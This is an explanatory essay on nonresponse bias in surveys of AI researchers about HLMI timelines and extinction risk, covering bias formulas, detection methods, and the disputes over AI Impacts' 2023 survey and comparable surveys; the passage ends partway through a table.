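# Nonresponse bias and surveys of AI researchers

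## What nonresponse bias is and how it is detected

Nonresponse bias is the gap between a survey's result and the result it would have had if everyone invited had answered. It arises when the people who decline differ from the people who answer, and differ in a way that bears on the question. Surveys that ask AI researchers when machines will outperform people, and how dangerous that may be, usually get answers from a fifth of those invited or fewer. Headlines have presented the results as what AI researchers think. Whether they are depends on the silent four fifths. (Whether the forecasts are correct is a separate matter, since a perfectly representative sample of researchers could still be wrong about the future.)

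Most of the theory comes from fields with longer experience of surveys, such as health research. The Catalog of Bias entry *Non-response bias* defines the problem as one of "systematic differences between responders and non-responders". In its main example, people in poor health tend to avoid health surveys, which makes the population look healthier than it is.

*The impact of non-response bias due to sampling in public health studies* (Cheung, ten Klooster and colleagues, 2017) gives an idea of how large nonresponse bias can be. It compared two neighbouring Dutch regions that surveyed teenagers in 2011. In Twente, pupils at participating schools had to fill in the questionnaire during a lesson, and 9,360 did. In IJsselland, the health service posted invitations to a random sample of teenagers, and 1,952 chose to take part. In the classroom sample, 41.5% had drunk alcohol in the past four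 weeks and 9.1% smoked daily, compared with 11.1% and 3.5% of the volunteers. Adults in the two regions drink and smoke at nearly the same rates, so geography is a poor explanation. The setting may account for some of the gap, because teenagers might admit to less at home than in class, but that effect would have to be very large to produce a nearly fourfold difference in drinking.

Nonresponse bias is a type of selection bias in which the reason for not responding is related to the survey's topic, according to a passage from Gabriel Weinberg and Lauren McCann's book *Super Thinking* quoted on the website Sloww. Researchers who miss the invitation because their inboxes are full don't bias the result unless people with full inboxes think differently about AI. Weinberg and McCann use the term "response bias" for inaccurate or untruthful answers from people who do take part.

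*Nonresponse Bias* (Koch and Blohm, 2016), a guideline for survey practitioners, distinguishes two forms of nonresponse. Unit nonresponse means not taking the survey at all, and item nonresponse means leaving part of it blank, by skipping a question or dropping out partway. Someone who starts a survey on AI and quits because they find the question about human extinction silly may still count towards the response rate (the share of invited people who took the survey) without being included in the extinction result.

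Nonresponse bias is different from coverage error, which occurs when the invitation list leaves out part of the population being studied. If a survey of AI researchers goes only to authors at a handful of conferences, an engineer who never publishes has no chance to answer or refuse, and following up with nonrespondents does not correct the omission. Cornesse and Bosnjak (2018), in *Is there an association between survey characteristics and representativeness?*, list coverage error separately from nonresponse error.

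### The two formulas

The standard expression for the bias, which Cornesse and Bosnjak take from the survey methodologist Robert Groves, is

$$\text{Bias}(\bar y_r) = \frac{M}{N}\left(\bar Y_r - \bar Y_m\right)$$

Here $\bar y_r$ is the respondents' average, the survey's headline figure. $N$ is the number of people invited and $M$ the number who did not answer, so $M/N$ is the nonrespondents' share. $\bar Y_r$ is the mean opinion among respondents and $\bar Y_m$ the mean among nonrespondents. For a yes-or-no view, each mean is the share of people who hold it.

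This version sorts people into two fixed camps. In practice the same person might answer a short survey and ignore a long one, or answer for money and not otherwise. Koch and Blohm therefore also give a version in which everyone has some probability of answering, the response propensity:

$$\text{Bias}(\bar y_r) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p, y)}{\bar p}$$

Here $y$ is a person's opinion, $p$ is that person's response propensity, and $\bar p$ is the average propensity, which corresponds to the response rate. The covariance, $\operatorname{Cov}(p, y)$, measures how much $p$ and $y$ vary together across everyone invited. It is positive if people with higher values of $y$ tend to be more likely to answer, negative if they tend to be less likely, and zero if there is no such tendency. If the covariance is zero, there is no bias, no matter how few people answer.

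In a hypothetical survey, the organisers invite 1,000 researchers, 300 of whom hold a certain view. Those who hold the view respond at a rate of 21% and the rest at 14%, a relative response rate of 1.5. The organisers therefore receive responses from 63 people who hold the view and 98 who don't. They report that about 39% of respondents (63 of 161) hold the view, when the true figure among those invited is 30%.

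Both formulas give the 9-point error. Of the 839 nonrespondents, 237 hold the view, or about 28%. The first formula gives 0.839 × (39.1 − 28.2), which is 9.1 points. For the second, the covariance of a yes-or-no view with response propensity is the share of holders times the share of others times the difference in their propensities, or 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.07 = 0.0147. Dividing by the average propensity of 0.161 gives 0.091, or 9.1 points. In this example, the share holding the view is much closer to the full thousand's 30% among nonrespondents (28%) than among the small group that answered (39%).

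The formulas apply to means and shares, so a claim about a median has to be restated as a claim about a share first. For example, the median answer to a question is 5% or more when at least half of people answer 5% or more.

### Why the response rate does not measure the bias

The error in the invented survey depends on the relative response rate, not on how low the overall response rate is. If holders answered at 63% and everyone else at 42%, the overall response rate would triple to 48%, but the organisers would still report 39%. They would also report 39% if the rates were 2.1% and 1.4%, because the relative response rate is still 1.5 in both cases. If both groups answered at 5%, the survey would be right on average, even though 95% of people didn't respond.

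The response rate limits how large nonresponse bias can be. Suppose respondents and nonrespondents differ by 40 points on some question. If 95% of people answer, that difference moves the result by 2 points; if 16% answer, it moves the result by almost 34. But the response rate does not reveal how much the two groups actually differ, so it cannot show whether a result is biased. Koch and Blohm conclude that no response rate is high enough to make a survey safe or low enough to make its results worthless. They add that bias is a property of individual questions rather than of a whole survey, so the same sample can be badly off on one question and fine on another. The Dutch volunteers, for example, gave a misleading picture of how common drinking and smoking were, but Cheung and colleagues found that the associations between one answer and another were about the same as in the classroom.

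In a 2008 meta-analysis of 59 specialised studies, Groves and Emilia Peytcheva found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and measured bias, according to a report on survey nonresponse by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body. An earlier meta-analysis by Groves found that much of the variation in bias lay between questions within the same study, as expected from the formulas. Direct experiments also suggest that response rates and bias are only weakly linked. Koch and Blohm describe a pair of American telephone surveys whose response rates differed by 25 percentage points but whose results barely differed. They also describe a German survey that had a response rate of 40% in its main study and 63% in a supplementary one, with different answers on only a few variables.

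Cornesse and Bosnjak's own later meta-analysis, of 69 articles, found a weak link between response rates and bias, whereas Groves and Peytcheva found almost none. It used two measures: how evenly the propensity to respond is spread across people with different recorded traits, and how far a survey's figures lie from a trusted outside benchmark. Surveys with higher response rates did better on both, but the response rate accounted for only about 8% of the variation on the first measure and 2% on the second, where the estimated effect was less than twice its standard error.

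*Against All Odds* (Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska, 2025), the largest recent study, found no link between response rates and nonresponse bias. It examined 776 European surveys from 1999 to 2020, a period in which response rates fell by 7 or 8 points a decade, and found no matching rise in bias. This is somewhat reassuring for surveys in general, but less so for surveys of AI researchers. The study could measure bias only in the balance of men and women, and only among couples living in two-person households. The typical response rate was around 50%, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the finding holds where rates are very low.

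### Four ways of detecting it

Organisers can calculate the response rate from their own records. They cannot directly calculate the other part of the formula, the difference between respondents and nonrespondents, because they do not have the nonrespondents' opinions. There are several indirect ways to assess it.

The easiest check compares respondents with everyone invited, using what the organisers already know about them. For researchers, that might be country, seniority or number of citations. If people from one country answered at twice the rate of people from another, the organisers can correct the imbalance by weighting. But balance on recorded traits is weak evidence of balance on opinions. Koch and Blohm cite another meta-analysis by Peytcheva and Groves, from 2009, in which bias in demographic traits did not predict bias in the answers the surveys had set out to collect. The Dutch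 data show the same weakness. Girls made up 55.8% of the volunteers against 48.5% of the population, and pupils on the more academic tracks made up 61.3% against an expected 50%. A check on traits would have revealed these imbalances, but they are far too small to explain a fall in reported drinking from 41.5% to 11.1%.

A second method compares people who answered at once with people who answered only after reminders. It relies on the continuum of resistance, which the Catalog of Bias describes as the idea that willingness to take part varies by degrees, so late respondents should resemble people who never respond. If answers shift between the first day and the last reminder, nonrespondents' answers would presumably be further in the same direction. Organisers can run this check on every question in the survey, including those about opinions. But the assumption usually goes untested, and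 Koch and Blohm point to a 1995 study by Lin and Schaeffer in which it did not hold. Someone may answer late because of a deadline or a holiday, which tells us little about people who chose not to answer. For health surveys, *Sample selection, recruitment and participation rates in health examination surveys in Europe* notes that some studies find differences between early and late respondents and others do not.

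Organisers can also follow up with a sample of the nonrespondents and try much harder to get answers, by offering more money, shortening the questionnaire, or phoning instead of emailing. This is the most direct method, since it collects opinions from people who had declined, but it costs the most. The answers are also harder to compare with the original ones, because a shorter questionnaire or a different medium can change them, as can the passing of time if opinions are shifting. Koch and Blohm consider it a more serious problem that some people don't respond to the follow-up either. If 40% of the sample responds, the organisers learn the opinions of that 40% but not those of the firmest refusers.

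The fourth method is an experiment. Before sending invitations, the organisers randomly choose who is offered payment and who is not, or who is offered a larger amount. Because the groups are random, they hold the same mix of opinions apart from random variation. If the payment brings in more people and changes the average answer, the extra people think differently from those who would have answered anyway, so opinion and response propensity must be linked. Koch and Blohm cite evidence that payment draws in people with little interest in the topic, so it may be especially useful when enthusiasts are likely to dominate the sample. They also warn that it can backfire if it appeals most to people who are already overrepresented.

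In the invented survey, suppose a payment raises the response rate of holders from 21% to 30% and that of everyone else from 14% to 28%. The paid group would then report 31% and the unpaid group 39%, so the organisers would detect the bias. If the payment instead doubled both rates, to 42% and 28%, both groups would report 39%, and the experiment would find no difference even though the bias was unchanged. Comparing early and late respondents can miss bias in the same way. If each reminder brings in holders at one and a half times the rate of everyone else, the early and late results will agree, but both will be wrong. A difference between the groups is therefore good evidence of bias, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that there is none, especially when the groups are small and chance variation can obscure a real difference.

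### Missing not at random

All these methods have the most difficulty with data that statisticians call missing not at random, meaning that whether people answer depends on their opinion, even among people who are alike in every recorded trait. Suppose, in the invented survey, that the view is more common in one country and that people there answer more often, but that within each country holders of the view and others answer at equal rates. Weighting by country would then remove the error. If holders instead answer more often than others in every country, at every career stage and at every level of citations, the data are missing not at random, and comparing recorded traits cannot detect this.

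Koch and Blohm describe two ways opinion and response can become linked. The thing being measured may affect participation directly, as when people who read poorly avoid a written survey about literacy. A third factor may also affect both, as when interest in politics makes people more likely to answer an election survey and influences how they vote. Organisers could adjust for interest in politics if they had a record of it for everyone invited, but invitation lists rarely include such information. Bailey (2018), in *Designing Surveys to Account for Endogenous Non-Response*, argues that weighting cannot solve bias from unmeasured factors like these and may make it worse. Statistical models of who chooses to respond can in principle correct for this bias, but most surveys do not collect the information the models need, and Bailey wants organisers to plan to collect it from the start. Randomising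 payments is one way to get this information, because a payment changes who answers without changing what anyone thinks about the topic.

### The two results in dispute

In AI, the argument about nonresponse bias centres on the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, or 15% of the people invited, excluding invitations that bounced or failed. Two results have drawn most of the attention. The median probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better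 and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continues without major disruption. Both results date from October 2023, although the journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) came out two years later. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in *Scientific American*, suggested that the survey may have leaned "toward an alarmist perspective". Including the people who did not respond would lower the extinction median below 5% if fewer than half of everyone invited would have answered 5% or more. The 2047 date comes from averaging individual forecasts, so including them would move it later if they expect HLMI later, on average, than the respondents do.

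## The case that low response rates make these surveys unreliable

Critics argue that researchers' opinions about AI affect whether they respond. A researcher who finds talk of superhuman machines confused or overblown has little reason to fill in a questionnaire about them, while a worried colleague may want to answer it. If that is right, the data are missing not at random, and weighting by country or seniority will not correct the bias.

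### Dreyfus and the 28 nonrespondents

Direct evidence of such a refusal comes from a survey older than the AI Impacts series. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent questionnaires to four groups of experts to ask when HLMI would arrive, and they reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined HLMI as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a lower bar than AI Impacts later set.

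Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, was one of those who declined. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote, adding that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. Müller and Bostrom had anticipated such objections. In their letter to the most-cited researchers, they asked for answers "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". But they also said that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which may have put sceptics off.

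To learn what nonrespondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random and urged them by personal email to respond. Eleven had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 17 were on a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors. Only three responded. The one from the conference gave a date for a 50% chance of HLMI that was some decades later than that group's median of 2048. The two from the most-cited list gave dates averaging about 2025, which is 25 years before their group's median of 2050. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that nonrespondents expect HLMI later, but said the sample was too small for a confident judgment.

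Three answers can show very little. If 80% of the nonrespondents expected HLMI later than the respondents' median, a random sample of three would still include two or more with earlier dates about 10% of the time. If 70% did, this would happen about 22% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with no bias and with a lot of it. The three also weren't a random sample, since 25 of the 28 ignored a personal appeal. People who respond to such an appeal are probably more often busy or forgetful than convinced, like Dreyfus, that the survey is a waste of time.

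Dreyfus's refusal is better evidence, but one case shows only that people sometimes refuse because of their opinions, not how often they do. His participation might not have changed the published dates either, because respondents could tick a box marked "never", and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their averages. Seven people ticked it when asked for the year by which HLMI would be 50% likely, and 28 did when asked about 90%.

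Familiarity with the organisers seems to have mattered too. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that supplied two of their groups, and these groups had the highest response rates. The rate was 65% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with human-level abilities in all areas), 49% among those from the philosophy conference, 29% among the most-cited authors and 10% in a Greek professional association. The AGI group, which received a fifth of the invitations but supplied 42% of the answers, was also the most worried. On average, its members gave a 24% probability of existential catastrophe if HLMI arrives, compared with 8% among the most-cited authors and 6% in the Greek association.

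Weighting each group by the number of people invited, rather than the number who answered, lowers the overall average from 17 or 18% to about 12%. Uneven response between groups therefore inflated the pooled figure by 5 or 6 points, in the direction critics expect. Müller and Bostrom published the results by group, so readers can correct for this, but any bias within each group is unknown. The AI Impacts surveys are less exposed to this problem because they invite authors from conferences and journals that other people run.

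### Objections to the 2023 survey

AI Impacts also met with refusals. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told *Scientific American* that he had read the questions and declined. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected that some asked respondents to assume that HLMI will eventually exist. This is a milder form of Dreyfus's complaint, but it is less clear how Dietterich's refusal affected the results. He wanted a careful analysis of each risk instead of guesses, and someone with that view could put the probability of extinction at 1% or at 10%.

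Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her survey invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that the people who answer have less email or are keen to have their voices heard, and so tend to be junior. Organisers can look up seniority and weight the responses for it, but they can't adjust for keenness in the same way because they have no record of it. Mitchell also complained that the invitation list left out the main conferences on AI ethics, which would be a coverage error rather than nonresponse bias.

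Some sceptics did take part. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, filled in the survey and later regretted it, calling the extinction questions "baseless speculation". The dispute is over whether the sample includes enough sceptics.

The article also reported unease about AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has come to treat AI as a threat to human survival. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI driving humanity extinct, and that beliefs within the group vary more than outsiders think. That is a fair answer to the charge that the organisers are biased, but the sample would still be skewed if researchers who dislike the movement recognise AI Impacts' name and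 delete the email.

A commenter called lilly made a more statistical version of the case on the Effective Altruism Forum, under AI Impacts' announcement of its 2023 survey results. The comment argued that many researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently if they had. Both must be true for nonresponse to bias the results. The commenter also expected respondents to be younger, lower paid, more often academic and more likely to know the previous AI Impacts survey than nonrespondents.

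Grace replied that the invitation had not told people the topic "that specifically". Another commenter said that people deciding whether to take the survey appeared to see only that it was about progress in AI. The commenter added that even for those who remembered the earlier survey, the direction of any effect was unclear. Publicity about extinction might attract worried researchers, or equally people who wanted to correct the record. Still, people can recognize a survey that has already been in the news even if the invitation is vague. Dietterich complained that the questions were slanted "as in previous years", so at least one invitee knew what kind of survey it was.

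A Harvard audience illustrates how far a self-selected group can differ from researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the audience's answers to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Their median answer before the event was between 40 and 60%, while the researchers' median in 2023 was 5%. Self-selection is only one likely reason for the gap, since the audience was a different population and answered a slightly altered question more than two years later. A general email about AI progress should also filter people much less than a public event does.

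Later in the forum exchange, lilly estimated that AI Impacts had paid respondents about $138,000 in total, and suggested inviting perhaps 4,000 people and offering each $100, which would cost only $120,000 even if the response rate doubled to 30%. Grace answered that AI Impacts had tried $100 the year before and "if anything it lowered the response rate". lilly found this hard to believe and asked whether the drop was statistically significant, but nobody in the thread answered.

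If the offer failed to raise the response rate, AI Impacts could not have bought a better one at that price. The organisers would also have learned little about reluctant researchers, because the offer did not bring in more people whose answers they could compare with the rest.

Grace also asked where lilly had got the idea that many AI researchers are unconcerned, and why that source was less biased than the survey. lilly cited conversations with two computer science professors, one of whom had said that the results did not match the views of friends and colleagues, and conceded that this gave other people little to go on. The critics have a plausible reason to think nonrespondents are less worried, but in this exchange they had no measurements to support it.

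### The 70% rule

lilly wrote that there "seems to be consensus" that a response rate below about 70% raises concerns about nonresponse bias. The support offered was the policies of medical journals: more than 60% for *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, and more than 65% for the *BMJ*. These are editors' rules about which surveys to publish, and both are lower than 70%. lilly cited no study showing that bias becomes serious below any of these numbers.

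The invented survey from the previous section shows why such a study would be hard to produce. Its organisers reported 39% instead of 30% because holders of the view were one and a half times as likely to answer as everyone else. They would make the same error at a response rate of 70% if 91% of the holders and 61% of the others answered. That survey would meet every threshold that lilly mentioned.

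A high response rate narrows the range of possible true values. If 39% of respondents hold a view and 70% of those invited have answered, the true share among everyone invited must lie between 27%, if none of the nonrespondents hold it, and 57%, if they all do. At a response rate of 15%, the limits are 6% and 91%. This difference is the best argument for taking the critics' numbers seriously. But the range widens steadily as the response rate falls, with no threshold at 70%, and where the truth lies within it depends on who refused. Koch and Blohm, as noted earlier, reject fixed cut-offs in either direction.

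Applied strictly, a 70% threshold would exclude the other surveys of AI researchers too, including the one most often contrasted with AI Impacts. The critics don't need this rule, because lilly also made a better argument. When 85% of people don't respond, and their opinions on the topic are likely to affect who does, the response rate alone can't rule out a large bias. This is correct, so judging the bias depends on what else the organisers know about the people who didn't respond.

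### How other surveys compare

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, contacted all 2,652 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences of 2018 and received 524 responses (20%) in late 2019 and early 2020. Respondents had lower h-indexes (a measure of a researcher's output and citations) than nonrespondents and more often worked in academia, much as Mitchell and lilly would have predicted. Zhang and colleagues found no "concerning levels of response bias", but they could compare only recorded traits, not opinions.

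Item nonresponse shrank the sample further. Of the 524 people who responded, 214 did not answer the forecasting questions, and a few others gave unusable answers. The forecasts therefore come from 296 people, or 11% of those contacted. A reader who sees only the 20% response rate will overestimate how many of the invited researchers gave usable forecasts.

Another result from Zhang and colleagues counts against the critics' argument. They wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey, and 24% responded, only slightly more than the 20% in the main group. If a lasting trait such as enthusiasm or fear about AI's future largely determined who answers, people who had already answered one such survey should have been far more likely to answer another. Old email addresses and fatigue with long questionnaires may have lowered their response rate. Even so, the small difference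 suggests that much of the decision to respond depends on circumstances rather than lasting traits.

Field (2025) relied more on personal contacts to recruit participants for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from one of the same conferences, and 111 (about 10%) took part. The list included some 20 of his LinkedIn contacts and AI safety researchers from a fellowship he took part in. Only 87 participants reached the final third of the questionnaire. Field acknowledges that experts interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, and he reports results separately by profession to limit this bias.

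Safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample, agreed most strongly that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. They do not account for the overall result, however, because the academics' average agreement was almost identical to that of the whole sample (3.95 and 3.92 on a five-point scale). Splitting the sample cannot show whether the academics who answered resemble those who didn't. Field also found that people familiar with certain ideas from AI safety were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23 for one concept). If familiarity also makes people more likely to answer a survey about AI safety, it would produce the bias critics describe, but Field had no data on nonrespondents to test whether it does.

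The largest survey of the group has the lowest response rate. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a team at University College London emailed 99,516 AI preprint authors in the summer of 2024, with two reminders and no payment. Recipients started 7,595 surveys, which the team reports as a response rate of 7.6%. After removing incomplete surveys and those without recorded consent, the team analysed 4,260, or 4.3% of the people invited. The team assumes some self-selection and reports no comparison with nonrespondents.

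| Survey | Invited | Responses | Response rate | Check on nonrespondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 549 | 170 | 31% | Pressed 28 of them and got three answers |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019–20 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% | Compared recorded traits |
| Field, published 2025 | 1,090 | 111 | About 10% | None reported |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 99,516 | 7,595 started, 4,260 analysed | 7.6% | None reported |

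The 15% response rate for AI Impacts' 2023 survey falls in the middle of this range. The rates aren't strictly comparable, since O'Donovan and colleagues count surveys started and AI Impacts excludes undelivered invitations.

### Why only 3% named existential risk

The UCL survey's best-known result seems to contradict AI Impacts' findings. The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team then labelled the answers by hand, with up to three labels each. Only 3.4% of the answers were labelled as existential risk. Malicious use was the most common label at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to media and policy attention to extinction.

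The 3% depends partly on how the team divided its categories. Karanam, the main coder, accepts in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future systems. Alignment and control (keeping AI systems in line with human values and under human control) was a separate category with 4.0% of answers, as were advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to the 3% gives 12% at most, and less if some answers had more than one of these labels. But other worries can be combined too, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

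AI Impacts had asked for a probability rather than a greatest worry. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 1,321 people answered one version of its extinction question, with a median of 5%. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance can still name misinformation as the greater worry, because they think a flood of it is nearly certain. If every AI researcher thought this way, AI Impacts would find a median of 5% and the UCL team would find nobody naming extinction. Something like this pattern seems to exist within the AI Impacts sample. One commenter on the forum summarised its respondents as particularly concerned about misinformation and more ambivalent about loss of control.

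The mean answer to the same question, 16.2%, is harder to reconcile with the UCL result than the median is. Since half the respondents answered 5% or less, the other half must have averaged at least 27%. Many people who put the chance of extinction or something like it above one in four would probably name it when asked for their greatest worry, but few of the UCL respondents did.

Selection could explain this difference, either because AI Impacts attracted too many worried researchers or because the UCL team attracted too few. The questions could explain it too, since people may assign a sizeable probability to a danger just described to them but not think of it unprompted. The invitation lists also differed, as AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues, while the UCL list included scientists from other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it.

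A critic who distrusts the AI Impacts survey because only 15% of people responded can't use a survey with half that response rate to show what the other 85% think. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as forecasters and doesn't allow for other ways of framing the risk, a criticism that would apply equally if everyone had responded.

The UCL data also give a rough idea of how much the result depends on the share of respondents who believe AGI is inevitable. About half agreed that it is, and 5% of them named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. If every respondent had agreed, the overall figure would still have been only about 5%, so having too many or too few believers in the sample could not by itself have changed the result much.

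## The case that the bias in the AI Impacts surveys is small

Researchers' opinions about AI can affect whether they answer a survey only if they have some idea of what it will ask. AI Impacts begins its defence by claiming that most of the people it invited had no idea what the survey would ask. Grace and colleagues present the evidence for this in their October 2025 journal paper, which covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace also responds to the objections one at a time in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

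### How AI Impacts recruited respondents in 2023

The organisers collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). They found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Messages to 1,607 of these addresses bounced or failed, which left 18,459 that worked. 3,270 people opened the survey and 2,778 answered at least one question, which AI Impacts counts as a response, so the response rate was 15%. Of the respondents, 2,650 (95%) finished, which seems to mean that they reached the last question.

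Of the 15,681 people who had working addresses and did not respond, only 492 (3%) had opened the survey. The rest ignored or rejected it without seeing any questions, having read the emails at most.

Grace and colleagues chose their recruitment measures because they expected them to attract people of all opinions. Most people received an announcement on 10 October, an invitation on 15 October and four reminders before the survey closed on 24 October. The announcement invited questions, and the team discussed concerns with researchers who wrote back. They also offered $50, or an equivalent reward such as a charitable donation, for taking the survey, which they estimated took a median of 16 minutes.

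They had tested the payment first. Before the main mailing, they assigned 5% of the addresses to a pilot group that was to get $50 and another 5% to a group that was to get nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so they extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. (On the forum, Grace had said that a $100 offer in 2022 did not raise the response rate. The pilot suggests that payment does help, at least compared with no payment.)

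An experiment like this can reveal a link between people's opinions and how likely they are to respond, but Grace and colleagues used it only to decide whether to pay, and they report no comparison of the two groups' answers. Such a comparison would have been weak because each group had about 1,000 people, so a 15% response rate would have produced about 150 responses from each. With so few responses, chance alone could produce a gap of 11 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace lists nonresponse bias among the survey's main limitations and describes a stronger test that the organisers could still run, in which they would pay some people much more than $50 and measure the effect.

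Grace and colleagues also defend the 15% response rate as normal. They cite a 2003 analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for invitation lists of more than 20,000 people was about 10%. This is a fair reply to the criticism that the organisers recruited poorly, but it is little evidence about bias.

### What people could tell from the invitation

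The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It did include some of the organisers' names and affiliations (the University of Oxford, the University of Bonn and AI Impacts) and links to earlier surveys. Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that the links revealed little, because the abstract of the 2016 paper covers only timelines and the web page about the 2022 survey does not mention extinction until some way down.

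That is a little generous. The web page, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), begins with background and methods, but the second point in its summary of results is that the median respondent gives a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Anyone who followed the link and scrolled down would have found this quickly, though presumably few people do that before deciding whether to delete an unsolicited email.

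Name recognition is harder to rule out as a source of bias. In 2022, Grace tried invitations with different logos and affiliations, including Oxford, AI Impacts, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an organisation known for its warnings about AI) and none at all. Every combination of logos she tried had a response rate of 8 or 9% before reminders. She acknowledges that this was not a careful experiment, since she also changed other parts of the invitation and sent it out in small batches. Similar response rates also don't rule out a difference in bias, because a logo could attract some worried researchers and put off an equal number of sceptics, which would make the bias worse without changing the response rate.

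The 2016 survey is better evidence, because few researchers can have heard of AI Impacts then. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports responses from 352 of the 1,634 authors contacted (21%). The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, the same as in 2022 and 2023. If publicity about extinction had drawn in worried researchers, the median should have risen as the survey became better known.

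The 2023 survey allows a similar check because it added four venues to the original two. Authors who had published only at the new venues were less likely to have come across the survey before, yet their date for a 50% chance of HLMI differed from the other respondents' by only about three months. Neither comparison rules out a bias unrelated to the survey's fame. If sceptics have always disliked speculating about the distant future, they could have been missing from every round.

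### Skipped questions and dropouts

Few people who started the 2023 survey quit before the end. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, excluding demographic, free-response and conditional questions. The most-skipped question, about when machines could do the job of an AI researcher, had a 90% response rate. The AI Impacts FAQ describes a worst case in which the least worried 5% of respondents quit before the end and the least worried 5% of the remainder skipped the second extinction question. The true medians for the two types of extinction question would then be at the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the recorded answers. Both are still 5%, so item nonresponse cannot explain the 2023 median.

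Grace also argues that not many researchers were put off from taking the survey at all because they expected questions about extinction. If many had been, others should have quit when they reached those questions, and hardly anyone did. This is some evidence, but people who start a survey have already shown some tolerance for its topic, and these respondents had $50 to gain by finishing.

The 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing may matter more than expected for a group of that size, though Grace considers their possible effect small. They could look at up to three pages of questions before they had to answer one, and the third page mentioned human extinction. If opinion had no effect on who opened the survey, which is a premise of the defence, then the 3,270 people who opened it are the representative sample, and 15% of that sample gave no answers. Among respondents, 58%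 gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. If all 492 would have given a lower probability, that share would fall to 49%, just short of the half needed for a median of 5%. That is very unlikely, since many probably left before the third page or meant to come back later.

Dropout was a much bigger problem in 2022. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people and 738 responded (17%), but only 536 of those finished (73%). If the 202 who left were the least worried, the median for all 738 would be at about the 31st percentile of those who finished. That is not far above the quarter of respondents who, AI Impacts reports, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. The argument from low dropout therefore works for 2023 but not for 2022.

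Comparing the two years gives mixed evidence on whether sceptics were the ones leaving. If they were, the 2022 respondents should look more worried than those in 2023. A larger share of them did give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance (48%, compared with 38% in 2023). But the median for that question was the same, as were the medians for the two extinction questions that AI Impacts asked in both years.

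### Comparing respondents with nonrespondents

In both 2016 and 2023, the organisers looked up public information about people who had not responded. For 2016, Grace and colleagues compared 406 respondents with a random sample of 399 nonrespondents. (They do not explain why 406 exceeds the 352 responses they report.) The two groups came from similar regions, which matters because forecasts varied widely by region. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74.

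Grace and colleagues also call the other differences small, though some were considerable. Nonrespondents averaged 4,528 citations and 11.1 years in the field, compared with 2,741 citations and 8.6 years for respondents. Women made up 10% of nonrespondents and 5% of respondents. All three differences were statistically significant. But none of these traits predicted when respondents expected HLMI, so correcting for them would probably change the forecast date very little.

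The 2023 comparison covered 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. Grace and colleagues write in their abstract that most groups responded at similar rates, with some large exceptions.

| Group | Participation in 2023 | How the group's answers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | Median extinction risk of 5%, the same as for academics |
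| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | Expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad |
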